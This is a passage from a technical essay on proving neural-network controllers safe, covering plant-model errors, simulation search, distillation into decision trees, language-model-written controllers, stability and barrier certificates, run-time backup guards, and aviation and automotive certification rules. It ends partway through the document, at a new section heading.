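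The step-by-step versions come from Euler's method, which assumes that the plant keeps its current rate of change for a whole step. Without friction, the cart on a spring should swing by the same amount each time, but Euler's method with half-second steps makes the swing grow by 12% per step, so it triples after ten steps. This explains why the cart reaches its goal in continuous time and misses it in the step-by-step version.

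Akinwande and colleagues list a time step of one second for the requirement that the cart stays within limits. At that length, the simulated cart breaks the limits at the third step whatever the network does, yet five of the six tools reported a proof. The listed time step is presumably a misprint, because otherwise the proofs would be false.

The plant can also include people. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend, and pilots respond with different accelerations. For one starting rate of descent in Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' competition, the aircraft stay far enough apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but come too close if the pilot always chooses the one that brings them nearer. The written requirement covers every choice, but the tools checked only these two fixed strategies. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS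 in time was a much more serious case of relying on assumed pilot behavior.

A prover can allow for some error in the plant model. Suppose wind can push the car in the lane example by up to 0.1 m at each step:

```
x′ = 0.5x + w,    w between −0.1 and 0.1
```

If x is at most 0.2, then x′ is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so a car that starts within 0.2 m of the centre never gets farther away than that. Of the plants in the CLIPPER comparison, only the unicycle has such a disturbance, and it is at most 0.0001. Larger disturbances make the sets grow faster and the proofs harder. The car's proof also depends on the disturbance limit of 0.1, which only measurements of the real car can justify.

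All of this also applies to hand-designed controllers. A cruise controller, for example, fails if the real engine is weaker than the modeled one. Most Design Verifier proofs leave out the plant, so a closed-loop proof for a small network can cover more than engineers usually prove about an ordinary Simulink controller.

Networks trained by reward carry an extra risk because their high scores may rely on errors in the simulator. If engineers also use the simulator's model for the proof, the proof will contain the same errors and won't reveal them. Checking the network against a separately built model, or against recordings from the real machine, would help expose them.

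### What classical theory gives without a search

Engineers can handle plant error better when the controller and plant are both linear. In the lane example, the distance from the centre is multiplied by 1 − b at each step, so the car returns to the centre for any b between 0 and 2. If the engineers' model has b = 0.5, the loop has a gain margin of four, meaning the real car could respond up to four times as strongly as the model predicts before the loop became unstable.

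Similar calculations give the delay that the loop can tolerate. Suppose the network's command takes effect d steps late:

| Delay in steps | The loop is stable for b below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |

With b = 0.5, the loop remains stable with a delay of two steps but not three. These results come from a short formula and hold for every starting position, for all time, and for a range of cars. A reachable-set proof for b = 0.5 holds only up to a finite time horizon, and it covers only one car unless the engineer includes the range of b in the proof.

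The formula has limits too. It shows that the car eventually returns to the centre, but not that it avoids the kerb on the way. It also ignores limits on the command. Take a plant that drifts away from the centre by itself, with a command that can't exceed 1 in either direction:

```
x′ = 1.2x + 0.5u,    u = −x, limited to between −1 and 1
```

Without the limit, x shrinks by 30% at each step from any starting point. With the limit, a start at x = 3 leads to 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1, and x keeps growing, because even the strongest correction is too weak for any start beyond 2.5. A limit that linear theory leaves out also caused the cruise controller's windup on a steep hill, so engineers of ordinary controllers need simulation or proof as well.

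A ReLU network is linear within each combination of active units, so engineers can calculate stability margins for small deviations from a normal operating point. Larger deviations move the loop between combinations with different formulas, and the loop can be unstable even if each formula would be stable by itself. The margins therefore carry over to a learned controller only near that point, and engineers lose the easily calculated guarantee that covers all starting positions and a range of plants.

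### Searching for failures by simulation

When engineers can't prove that the closed loop is safe, they usually simulate it and look for failures. Verification tools often start this way too. CORA runs random simulations first, and if one violates the requirement, it repeats that run with sets of states so that rounding can't produce a false alarm. JuliaReach first tries an extreme starting state. For the aeroplane benchmark, it used the highest allowed value of every variable and found a violation within seven commands, in two seconds of computing time.

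Random simulation works less well for rare failures. For each type of encounter, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations, the batch size used in an earlier study of the networks' collision risk. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When their vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so more than nine batches in ten would probably contain none, and an engineer who ran only one would most likely have concluded that the system was safe.

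If 1.5 million random encounters contain no collision, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 500,000 would end in a collision, but only if real encounters resemble the simulated ones. The random runs also missed whole regions of failure. In the same-altitude collisions from those runs, the aircraft's own speed never exceeded 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

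Engineers can also guide the simulations with the kind of scored search that found the faults in the water tanks, using the smallest distance between the aircraft as the score. The search works best if this distance shrinks gradually as the starting state changes. The score provides less guidance if a failure depends on a sudden switch between advisories, such as the one at 180 degrees.

Simulation can also include what the proofs leave out. The earlier ACAS Xu simulations had noisy sensors and aircraft that changed speed, and a Simulink model can add wind, worn brakes or a pilot who reacts late without becoming much harder to run. Engineers often have to choose between a proof about a simple plant and a large sample of runs on a realistic one. If they can do both, they can use the proof to rule out failures under ideal conditions and the simulations to test the conditions that the proof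 left out.

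## Readable replacements, proof certificates and run-time guards

When a closed loop is too hard to prove safe, engineers can replace the network with a decision tree or a short program, train a second function that makes the proof simpler, or add a small checked controller that takes over before the network causes harm.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of nested comparisons with an output at the end of each path. A crude one for cruise control has two comparisons and three outputs, called leaves:

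```
if speed error > 1:         throttle = 0.6
else if speed error > 0:    throttle = 0.3
else:                       throttle = 0.1
```

Provers handle comparisons well, as they did in the sensor voter. But it is hard to train a good tree directly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that an earlier method could not reliably balance a pole on a cart. They therefore train a network first and then copy its behaviour into a tree, using a method called VIPER:

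1. Run the network in a simulator and record its action in every state it reaches.
2. Fit a tree to these examples, giving more weight to states in which a wrong action would cost the most.
3. Run the tree in the simulator and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the collection, fit a new tree and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

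The third step is needed because the tree's small errors lead to states that the network never reached. If a tree lets a car drift half a metre from the centre of its lane, it has to steer back, and the network's own drives may contain no example of this. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, made about 40,000 small controllers by copying networks, and got worse results when they used only the network's own runs. The weights in the second step keep the tree small. On the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes (comparisons and leaves) for a perfect score with the weights and 7,967 without them.

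They tried a full proof on a simpler version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. Neither their network nor a tree with only 31 nodes missed the ball in 50 test games. The tree never loses if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same guarantee then applies again. The solver Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

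Bastani and colleagues found two fixes for this, and Z3 took less than five seconds to prove that each one works. One adds a comparison at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region, and the other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9. The extra comparison is a local repair of a kind that engineers can't make to a network, and they can link it to the failure it prevents.

Copying the network into the tree introduced this fault, which the original did not have. A proof about the tree also does not apply to the network, so the product has to contain the tree.

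In 2018, trees were also much faster to verify than networks. Checking how much the inputs could vary without changing the action took under three seconds per state for the Pong tree, while Reluplex took between 12 seconds and more than an hour for a network. This advantage is probably smaller now, because network provers have improved and the plant is often the harder part of a closed-loop proof. The plant in the simplified Pong is very easy because the ball moves in straight lines.

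### What the tree loses

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves on standard simulated tasks. These are some of their average scores, where higher is better:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | −84 | −86 |
| Swim with a jointed body | 355 | 355 |
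| Land a spacecraft, engines on or off | 149 | 233 |
| Land a spacecraft, variable thrust | 262 | 236 |
| Walk on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Run as a "half-cheetah", a flat two-legged robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees do about as well as the networks on the simple tasks, and better on one of the landings, but lose around half the score on the two running and walking robots. Similarly, Kohler and colleagues found that their small controllers almost always matched the network on simple control tasks but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games. None solved Seaquest, which has 180 state variables.

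One reason is that an ordinary tree gives the same output for every state in a leaf. Suppose the right command is the average of several inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the tree must come within 0.05 of it everywhere. The tree then needs 20 leaves for one input, 400 for two and at least 64 million for six, although a single linear formula gives the exact answer. In practice a tree only has to be accurate in the states the machine reaches, so the growth is less extreme. Engineers can also put a linear formula in each leaf. Bastani and colleagues did this for the pole on a cart and needed only three nodes.

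The loss also depends on the size of the tree and the quality of the network. On the half-cheetah task, Bastani and colleagues' tree scored 4,014, only 4% below their network's 4,189. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, several times as many as Ringer and Tokic allowed, and the network scored less than half as high as Ringer and Tokic's.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an engineer can always list the comparisons that led to an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) are more useful to a prover than to a reviewer, because they have about 1,800 comparisons per agent at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

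Pruning can make these trees smaller. Ringer and Tokic remove branches that the controller rarely uses, run the tree again after each cut, and undo the cut if the score falls too far. For the landing task with variable thrust, they reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average score fell from 236 to 206. A rarely used branch may handle an emergency, though, so a high average score doesn't show that the cut was safe. Engineers would have to repeat any proof on the pruned tree.

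### When an AI system writes the controller

A readable controller can be a short program instead of a tree. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that behave like a trained network and tested them on simulated car racing. Language models can now write such programs without a network to copy.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write a Python controller for Pong, study a record of the game and revise the program. One version moved the paddle towards the ball's current position and lost by 8 points, because the paddle kept arriving late. The model then changed the target:

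```
target = ball position + 5 × ball velocity
```

It also made the paddle's positioning more precise, and the next version won by 18 points. A reviewer can see what the 5 is for. The language model plays no part once the program is finished, so engineers only need to verify the program, as they would if a colleague had written it.

For simulated robots, the language model chose useful quantities, such as body posture and forward speed, and a random search fitted the weights that turn them into motor commands. The last step limits each command to the permitted range, like a saturation block in Simulink. The half-cheetah controller scored 3,959, well below Ringer and Tokic's network, although the two studies may have used different versions of the task. The humanoid controller scored 473, mostly for staying upright, and the robot typically finished 0.44 m behind its starting point. Ahmed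 and colleagues tested all of these controllers in simulation but did not prove any properties of them.

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 174 programs for rolling hot steel. Each pass makes a slab thinner, and the program chooses the reduction, the waiting time and the rolling speed. An automatic audit proved key safety properties of all 174 programs, typically in about 0.05 seconds each. The best program scored 55.5 in simulation, compared with 41.0 for a simple program that the researchers wrote by hand.

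But over 81 test cases, the best program exceeded the limits on force or torque 13 times, while the hand-written one did so four times. The audit covered the program's commands, not the forces they produced. The best program also stalled under unfamiliar conditions. No property had required it to make progress, so it could stop rolling and still stay within every limit on its commands.

A prover can also help the language model correct its code. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write robot controllers in Java. Their software extracted a formal model from the code, ran three provers on it and turned each failed proof into an instruction for the next attempt. All 15 runs, five for each of three controllers, ended with fully verified code. None of 30 attempts without feedback did, and reporting only compilation errors was not enough either.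 The controllers consist mainly of mode logic, which suits provers, and the proofs apply to the Java code only if the extracted model matches it.

### AI-written Simulink models

MathWorks now offers tools of this kind for Simulink itself. *MathWorks Brings Trusted AI to Embedded Systems Development in MATLAB and Simulink* (Oliver, 2026) describes Simulink Copilot, which arrived with release R2026a, as an assistant that explains models, finds blocks and suggests fixes. MathWorks' *Simulink Agentic Toolkit* connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to Simulink. An agent can draft requirements, link them to blocks, build or change a model, run simulations and write tests. When it troubleshoots a fault, it applies a fix only after the engineer approves.

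*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents build Simulink models from written specifications. Its 101 tasks covered systems such as aircraft, batteries and robots, and each model was tested in simulations that the agents had not seen. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, scored 42.9 out of 100, compared with 96.0 for the reference models. The agent delivered a model in 95% of its attempts. The model ran in 86% of attempts, and in 77% it also had the required functions and connections.

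The scoring is strict because it combines up to six aspects of performance by multiplication. A model with equally weighted scores of 90 and 10 on two aspects gets 30, not the average of 50. The tested models date from spring 2026 or soon after, and newer ones may do better.

In one run, seven of the 39 models that closely resembled the reference scored zero, so resemblance gives a reviewer weak evidence that a model works. Eight of the 31 models that scored at least 70 had severely disordered layouts, with overlapping blocks or signal lines that were hard to follow. Zhang and colleagues could tidy the layouts without changing what the models did.

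Like a human engineer, the agent needed simulation to try out the model and correct it. On ten tasks that Opus 4.8 had handled well, its average score fell from 78 to 8 when it could not run simulations.

Once an agent has built an ordinary diagram of sums, limits and modes, the usual pipeline applies, but the requirements may not be independent of the diagram. MathWorks suggests using agents to write requirements for an existing model, which again means checking the diagram against a specification derived from it. If the same agent also writes the links and the tests, they can all be consistent with the diagram and still be wrong. Someone who has not relied on the diagram should check the content of the requirements.

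### Certificates of stability and safety

When a tree or program loses too much performance on a task, engineers can keep the network and look for a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. If the numbers meet a few conditions, the closed loop is stable or safe. Engineers can find the function by any method, as long as a prover can confirm that it meets the conditions.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the machine settles at a target state. Its conditions are:

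```
V(target) = 0
V(x) > 0              for every other state x
V(next x) < V(x)      for every state x except the target
```

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares V to stored energy, which runs down until the machine comes to rest. For a plant that changes continuously, the third condition is that V's rate of change is negative.

Take the car that halves its distance x from the lane centre at each step, and add a gust of wind y that pushes it sideways and fades by half each time:

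```
x′ = 0.5x + y
y′ = 0.5y
```

The distance from the centre is not a Lyapunov function, because a car in the centre moves away from it when the gust arrives. But V = |x| + 4|y| works. Its next value is at most 0.5|x| + 3|y|, which is no more than three quarters of its current value. A car that starts in the centre with a gust of 1 behaves as follows:

| Step | Distance x | Gust y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
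| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.75 |

A controller can perform well without being stable. Bastani and colleagues' first controllers for the pole on a cart had perfect scores but were not stable, because the score only measured whether the pole stayed up. They then copied a classically designed controller into a decision tree and found a Lyapunov function for the tree in 3.9 seconds. The function guarantees that the cart and pole settle if every state variable starts within 0.03 of the target, which is a very small region. This guarantee applies to a polynomial approximation of the plant.

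To prove safety, engineers use a barrier function B, which separates the starting states from the dangerous ones:

```
B(x) ≥ 0                               for every starting state
B(x) < 0                               for every dangerous state
if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(next x) ≥ 0        for every state x
```

The machine starts on the safe side of the barrier and can never cross it. Suppose the kerb is 3 m from the centre of the lane, and the car starts in the centre with a gust of at most 1. The Lyapunov function above starts at no more than 4 and never rises, so it proves only that the car stays within 4 m of the centre. Using |x| + 2.5|y| instead lowers the limit to 2.5 m, so B = 2.5 − |x| − 2.5|y| is a barrier and the car never reaches the kerb. Unlike most reachable-set proofs, this one covers all future steps.

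### Training a certificate

Engineers traditionally build Lyapunov functions by hand, often from the physics of the machine. When the physics gives no good guess, they can train a network to be the certificate. The barrier above is already a small network, because |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Abate describes a loop in which one program trains the certificate and another tries to refute it:

1. The learner picks sample states and adjusts the certificate until it meets the conditions on all of them.
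2. The verifier searches all states for one that breaks a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

For the car in the wind, suppose the learner has to find a Lyapunov function of the form |x| + c|y|. The rounds might go like this:

| Weight c | Verifier's result |
|---|---|
| 0 | With x = 0 and y = 1, V rises from 0 to 1 |
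| 1 | In the same state, V rises from 1 to 1.5 |
| 2.5 | Proved |

The learner can adjust the controller and the certificate together so that they fit each other. If the loop never finds a valid certificate, the controller may be unsafe, or the certificate may have the wrong form.

Proving the conditions takes the most computation. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) tested barrier networks for a satellite approaching another in orbit. The system has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity.

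| Hidden layers × units per layer | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Proved | 50 seconds |
| 4 × 8 | Proved | 253 seconds |
| 8 × 16 | No answer | Over 2 hours |
| 16 × 16 | Counterexample | 6 seconds |

The largest certificate they proved therefore had 32 hidden units, about a tenth as many as an ACAS Xu network. A likely reason is that a barrier condition involves the plant's motion as well as the network's output. The number of state variables also matters, because a simple method that checks 100 values of each variable needs a trillion points for the satellite, and each additional variable multiplies that by 100.

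A certificate gives engineers something definite to link to a safety requirement, but they have to prove its conditions again whenever they retrain the controller. The proof also holds only for the modelled plant. Henzinger and colleagues' satellite model is linear and has known thrust limits, and a real satellite with a stuck thruster would not match it.

### Handing over to a backup controller

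The Simplex design avoids proving anything about the network. A monitor watches the machine while the network controls it, and hands control to a simple, verified backup controller before the machine becomes unsafe. Deciding when to switch is difficult, because the backup may be too late if the monitor waits until the machine is in danger.

Suppose a network drives a car at speed v, and a stationary obstacle is d metres ahead. The backup brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs v²/12 metres to stop. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the network can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the time before the next check, the car could travel 0.1v + 0.015 metres and gain 0.3 m/s. The monitor therefore has to switch if:

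```
d  <  0.1v + 0.015 + (v + 0.3)² / 12
```

At 20 m/s, the car needs 33.3 m to stop, but the monitor switches at 36.4 m. The extra 3 m covers the worst thing the network could do before the next check. Engineers have to prove that:

- the backup stops the car before the obstacle whenever d is at least v²/12
- if the monitor leaves the network in control, d is still at least v²/12 at the next check, whatever the network commands
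- the code for the monitor, the switch and the backup is correct and always finishes in time

The quantity d − v²/12 is a barrier function for the backup. It stays constant while the car brakes, so if it starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

The proof represents the network only as "any acceleration up to 3 m/s²", which is how Design Verifier treats a block it can't analyse. Engineers could therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof. The monitor and backup are also ordinary control logic, so they fit the Simulink pipeline well. One controller in Wei and colleagues' study is a guard of this type for an underwater vehicle, which overrides the operator's commands when a collision is near. It has four modes and 13 transitions between them, and the Java version is 613 lines long.

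The guard can be too cautious. It brakes at 36.4 m even if the network was about to brake by itself, and it treats a car in front as a stationary obstacle, which would make it useless in dense traffic. Engineers could let the car follow more closely by assuming that the car in front never brakes harder than some limit, but the proof would then depend on that assumption. They also need a rule for giving control back to the network, or the two controllers might alternate several times a second.

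A run-time guard also needs a backup to switch to. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so a guard for ACAS Xu would need an escape manoeuvre that works against every intruder the aircraft might meet.

### Monitors that do less

The monitor in MathWorks' ACAS Xu model instead detects inputs outside the range for which the networks were designed. Because both simulated aircraft fly at constant speed, it checks only the distance between them. It does not detect danger. In the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the networks gave bad advice while the intruder was within range, so the monitor would presumably have accepted it. MathWorks also describes no backup controller to take over after a rejection.

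Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor for certificates that are too large to prove in advance. It is given the limits of the satellite's thrusters but not the workings of the controller. Every 0.1 seconds, it calculates which states the satellite could reach within a chosen time. If some of them are dangerous, it checks the barrier conditions along the part of the boundary that the satellite could reach. It can then issue a warning or trigger a backup.

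Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, so engineers would also need to know the longest a check could take.

The number of warnings depends heavily on how far ahead the monitor checks. For the 16-layer certificate, which had failed the full proof, it gave a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means the satellite might reach a state that breaks one of the conditions, not that it was about to become unsafe. A short look-ahead can leave the backup too little time, but a long one can interrupt many harmless manoeuvres.

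### What a guard cannot detect

A guard is only as good as its model of the plant. The proof was correct, but it assumed a dry road. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking from 20 m/s when it is 36.4 m from the obstacle hits it at about 10 m/s. Engineers can assume 4 m/s² from the start, but the guard then has to switch at 53.5 m on every road.

A run-time guard also depends on its sensors. If the guard takes its distance readings from the same camera that feeds the network, and that camera misses a pedestrian, neither the guard nor the network will brake. A separate radar would help, provided that it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the camera.

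The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why a run-time guard should not rely on the same sensor as the controller it checks. A guard that allowed MCAS to push the nose down only at a high angle of attack would have approved its commands on the Lion Air flight, because both would have read the same faulty sensor. A limit on the stabiliser's total movement would have been more useful, since it does not depend on the angle of attack.

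## What certification rules ask of a checked model and of a trained network

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator that the software is safe. A proof or a run-time guard helps only if the regulator accepts it as evidence. The US regulator, the FAA, and its European counterpart, EASA, both accept evidence that follows DO-178C, a software standard from 2011. It sets a number of objectives, depending on how much harm a failure could do:

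| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

A condition is one part of a decision, such as "the flaps are up" in "if the flaps are up and the autopilot is off". Level A tests have to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

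Engineers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Each piece of code has to trace to a low-level requirement, and each low-level requirement to a high-level one. Engineers have to give a reason for any requirement that is an exception, called a derived requirement, and show it to the safety analysts. They also write tests from the requirements and have to account for any code that these tests never run.

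DO-331, the supplement for model-based development, distinguishes specification models, which express high-level requirements, from design models, which contain the detail needed for the code. One diagram can't be both, and each needs separate requirements above it, so a team can't use a diagram as its own specification. Engineers also have to look for parts of a design model that no requirement-based test exercises. This search should expose blocks like the unexplained pitch-rate limit in the autopilot example. EUROCAE, the European body that writes these standards jointly with US organisations, lists a revision of the supplement for 2030 in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

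### What a proof can replace

Suppose a team has proved on its diagram that the autopilot is off after 13 bad readings in a row. Under DO-333, the supplement for formal methods, the proof can replace a manual review of the diagram against that requirement. Formal proof can also replace tests of the finished program, but only if the team proves the property on the machine code or shows that every translation step preserved it.

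Some tests on the real processor are always needed, because a proof about code doesn't cover a wrongly connected sensor or a chip that behaves differently from its manual. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, said in slides from 2019 that formal methods can eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

A team that replaces tests with proofs also loses the coverage measurement, so it has to show in other ways that:

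- its proofs cover each requirement completely
- the requirements cover everything the software is meant to do, which no prover can check
- data do not flow between parts of the program in unintended ways
- the code contains nothing extra

DO-333 also requires that the method be sound, that its notation have an exact mathematical meaning, and that the team justify every assumption. Design Verifier's verdict "valid under approximation" would therefore need an argument that the approximation can't affect the result. Even a plain "valid" needs support, because Ishii and colleagues found false proofs in which Design Verifier missed overflows to infinity.

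### What the team must show about its tools

A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. DO-178C sets the qualification level, from 1 (the strictest) to 5, and DO-330 describes the evidence for each:

| Software level | Tool could put an error into the product | Tool could miss an error, and the team also skips other checks because of it | Tool could only miss an error |
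|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A code generator belongs in the first column. Qualifying one at level 1 takes about as much work as developing level A software. Otherwise, the team has to verify the generated code as if a person had written it. A prover usually belongs in the last column, but it moves to the middle one if, for example, the team uses its results to leave out a run-time overflow check. At level 5, the team must show that the tool meets the team's needs in the setting where they use it, but not how the supplier developed it.

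This favours provers whose proofs a small program can check. If that program checks every proof, only the program needs qualification, however large the prover is. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A coding agent that draws a Simulink diagram could therefore avoid qualification, but the verification would have to catch all of its mistakes.

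### The rules for cars

The counterpart for cars is ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. It rates hazards from A to D (the most serious) by the severity of the possible injuries, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control the car. Rating the last factor requires assumptions about people, as Boeing's rating of MCAS did. For each level, the standard states how strongly it recommends each method. To check individual software units, it recommends formal verification at levels C and D and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. It recommends back-to-back tests of model and code more strongly. A carmaker can therefore meet the standard at level D without proving any property, if it uses enough of the other methods. Tools need qualification only if they could introduce or miss an error that the rest of the process would probably not catch.

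### Which objectives a network cannot meet

DO-178C works quite well for turning a finished network into code, because engineers can treat the network's layers and weights as low-level requirements and trace each line of C to a layer. The difficulty is in tracing the weights to higher-level requirements. The requirement that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score doesn't determine any particular weight, so all 13,305 numbers in an ACAS Xu network would be derived requirements. Engineers would have to justify each one, and the only justification available is that training produced it.

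The coverage objective, by contrast, is too easy for a network to meet. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can give 100% coverage. If the test turns one ReLU unit in a layer on and another off, every decision in that layer's code takes both outcomes, which is enough even for level A.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, trace these concerns to an industry study, AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020). It was one of two early reports to conclude that the existing methods are not enough on their own for machine learning.

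### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in the learning process. Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the network and checking the result, which makes a W. The objectives below come from Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of EASA's guidance, and the examples show what they might mean for a learned cruise controller:

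| EASA objective | What engineers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled | The recordings include steep hills and heavy loads |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The network meets its performance targets on independent data | The speed error stays under 1 m/s on drives not used in training |
| LM-03 | They have identified the training software and hardware, and qualified them if they rely on them as evidence | A record of every library version |
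| LM-04 | There is a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs | See below |
| LM-06 | Converting the trained network for the product does not degrade it | Rounding the weights to 8 bits does not upset the speed control |

Traceability in this scheme links the deployed network to its training run and data, which helps an engineer find the source of a fault, but it doesn't connect a requirement to particular weights.

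The limit in LM-04 can come from statistics. If a network fails on a share p of n independent test cases, then with confidence 1 − δ its true failure rate is at most:

```
p + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )
```

With 10,000 test cases and 99% confidence, the added margin is 1.5 percentage points, so a network that fails on 2% of the tests should fail on no more than 3.5% of real cases. This assumes that the test cases resemble real use and are independent. Consecutive readings from one drive are not independent.

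Such limits are far too loose for the most critical functions. Regulators expect an airliner system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone. DO-178C avoids the problem for ordinary software by relying on requirements and code that people can review, which a network lacks, instead of requiring a failure rate.

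### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal. They respond to the EU's AI Act and set general specifications for trustworthy AI. By September 2026, EASA was working on applying them to individual areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

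EASA's earlier guidance concentrated on networks trained in advance on labelled examples and left out controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in August.

The matching industry standard, ED-324 from EUROCAE and ARP6983 from the US body SAE, has taken longer than planned. A committee presentation in August 2025 gave a publication target of June 2026 (Jahn, 2025), and EUROCAE's annual report later gave the third quarter. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also intends to exclude A and B at first. A network that steers an airliner, where a failure could be catastrophic, would therefore be outside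 both the first edition and EASA's initial scope.

Formal methods are part of this work but apparently not compulsory. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them as one of several emerging methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announces a talk by two committee members, including Cofer, on how ED-324 uses formal methods.

For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a provisional type of standard. It supplements ISO 26262 with requirements on data, training, testing and monitoring in use. The carmaker has to combine the evidence into an argument that the AI system is safe. As in ISO 26262, a proof can be part of that evidence but is not required.

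### A bearing, a cruising altitude and a runway

In April 2023, EASA and Collins published ForMuLA, a study of formal methods for learning assurance. Their test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, which helps ground crews plan maintenance. They used formal methods and statistics to examine the quality of the data, whether small input changes could change the estimate significantly, and whether the network behaved as intended. For example, one intended behaviour might be that stronger signs of wear never lengthen the predicted life.

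EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for some of its key objectives, but that the tools would have to handle larger networks and more inputs. Provers have improved considerably since then. Cofer (2023) lists positioning Collins as a technology leader among the study's goals, so the study was not a neutral trial.

Collins has also taken a network through part of the US process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose this function because a failure would be minor (level D). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an "issue paper", a document that records how Collins would show compliance for this one case. They describe evidence covering the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results, but do not mention a proof.

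The FAA has also paid for research on more critical uses. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, imagine an aircraft that has just landed itself. Networks use images from three cameras to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and which way it is pointing, and an autopilot uses these estimates to steer. The researchers treat the system as level A to make the exercise demanding.

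They replace the long list of objectives with three "overarching properties" that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative:

- Intent: the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified in all foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the specification doesn't call for causes no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity looks like the hardest property to show for a network, because nobody can point to the parts that the specification doesn't call for. The researchers look for failures in the network, in each camera's subsystem and in the whole system, and they also place a requirement on the flight management system that uses the estimates. Having three cameras protects against one dirty lens, but the networks may all make the same mistake if they were trained on the same images. The researchers conclude that the approach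 is a strong foundation but needs more work to be robust and practical.

These networks all estimate or advise, and a person or an ordinary program decides what to do with the result. They are therefore weak precedents for a controller network that moves the throttle or the stabiliser itself.

### Whether a good process is enough

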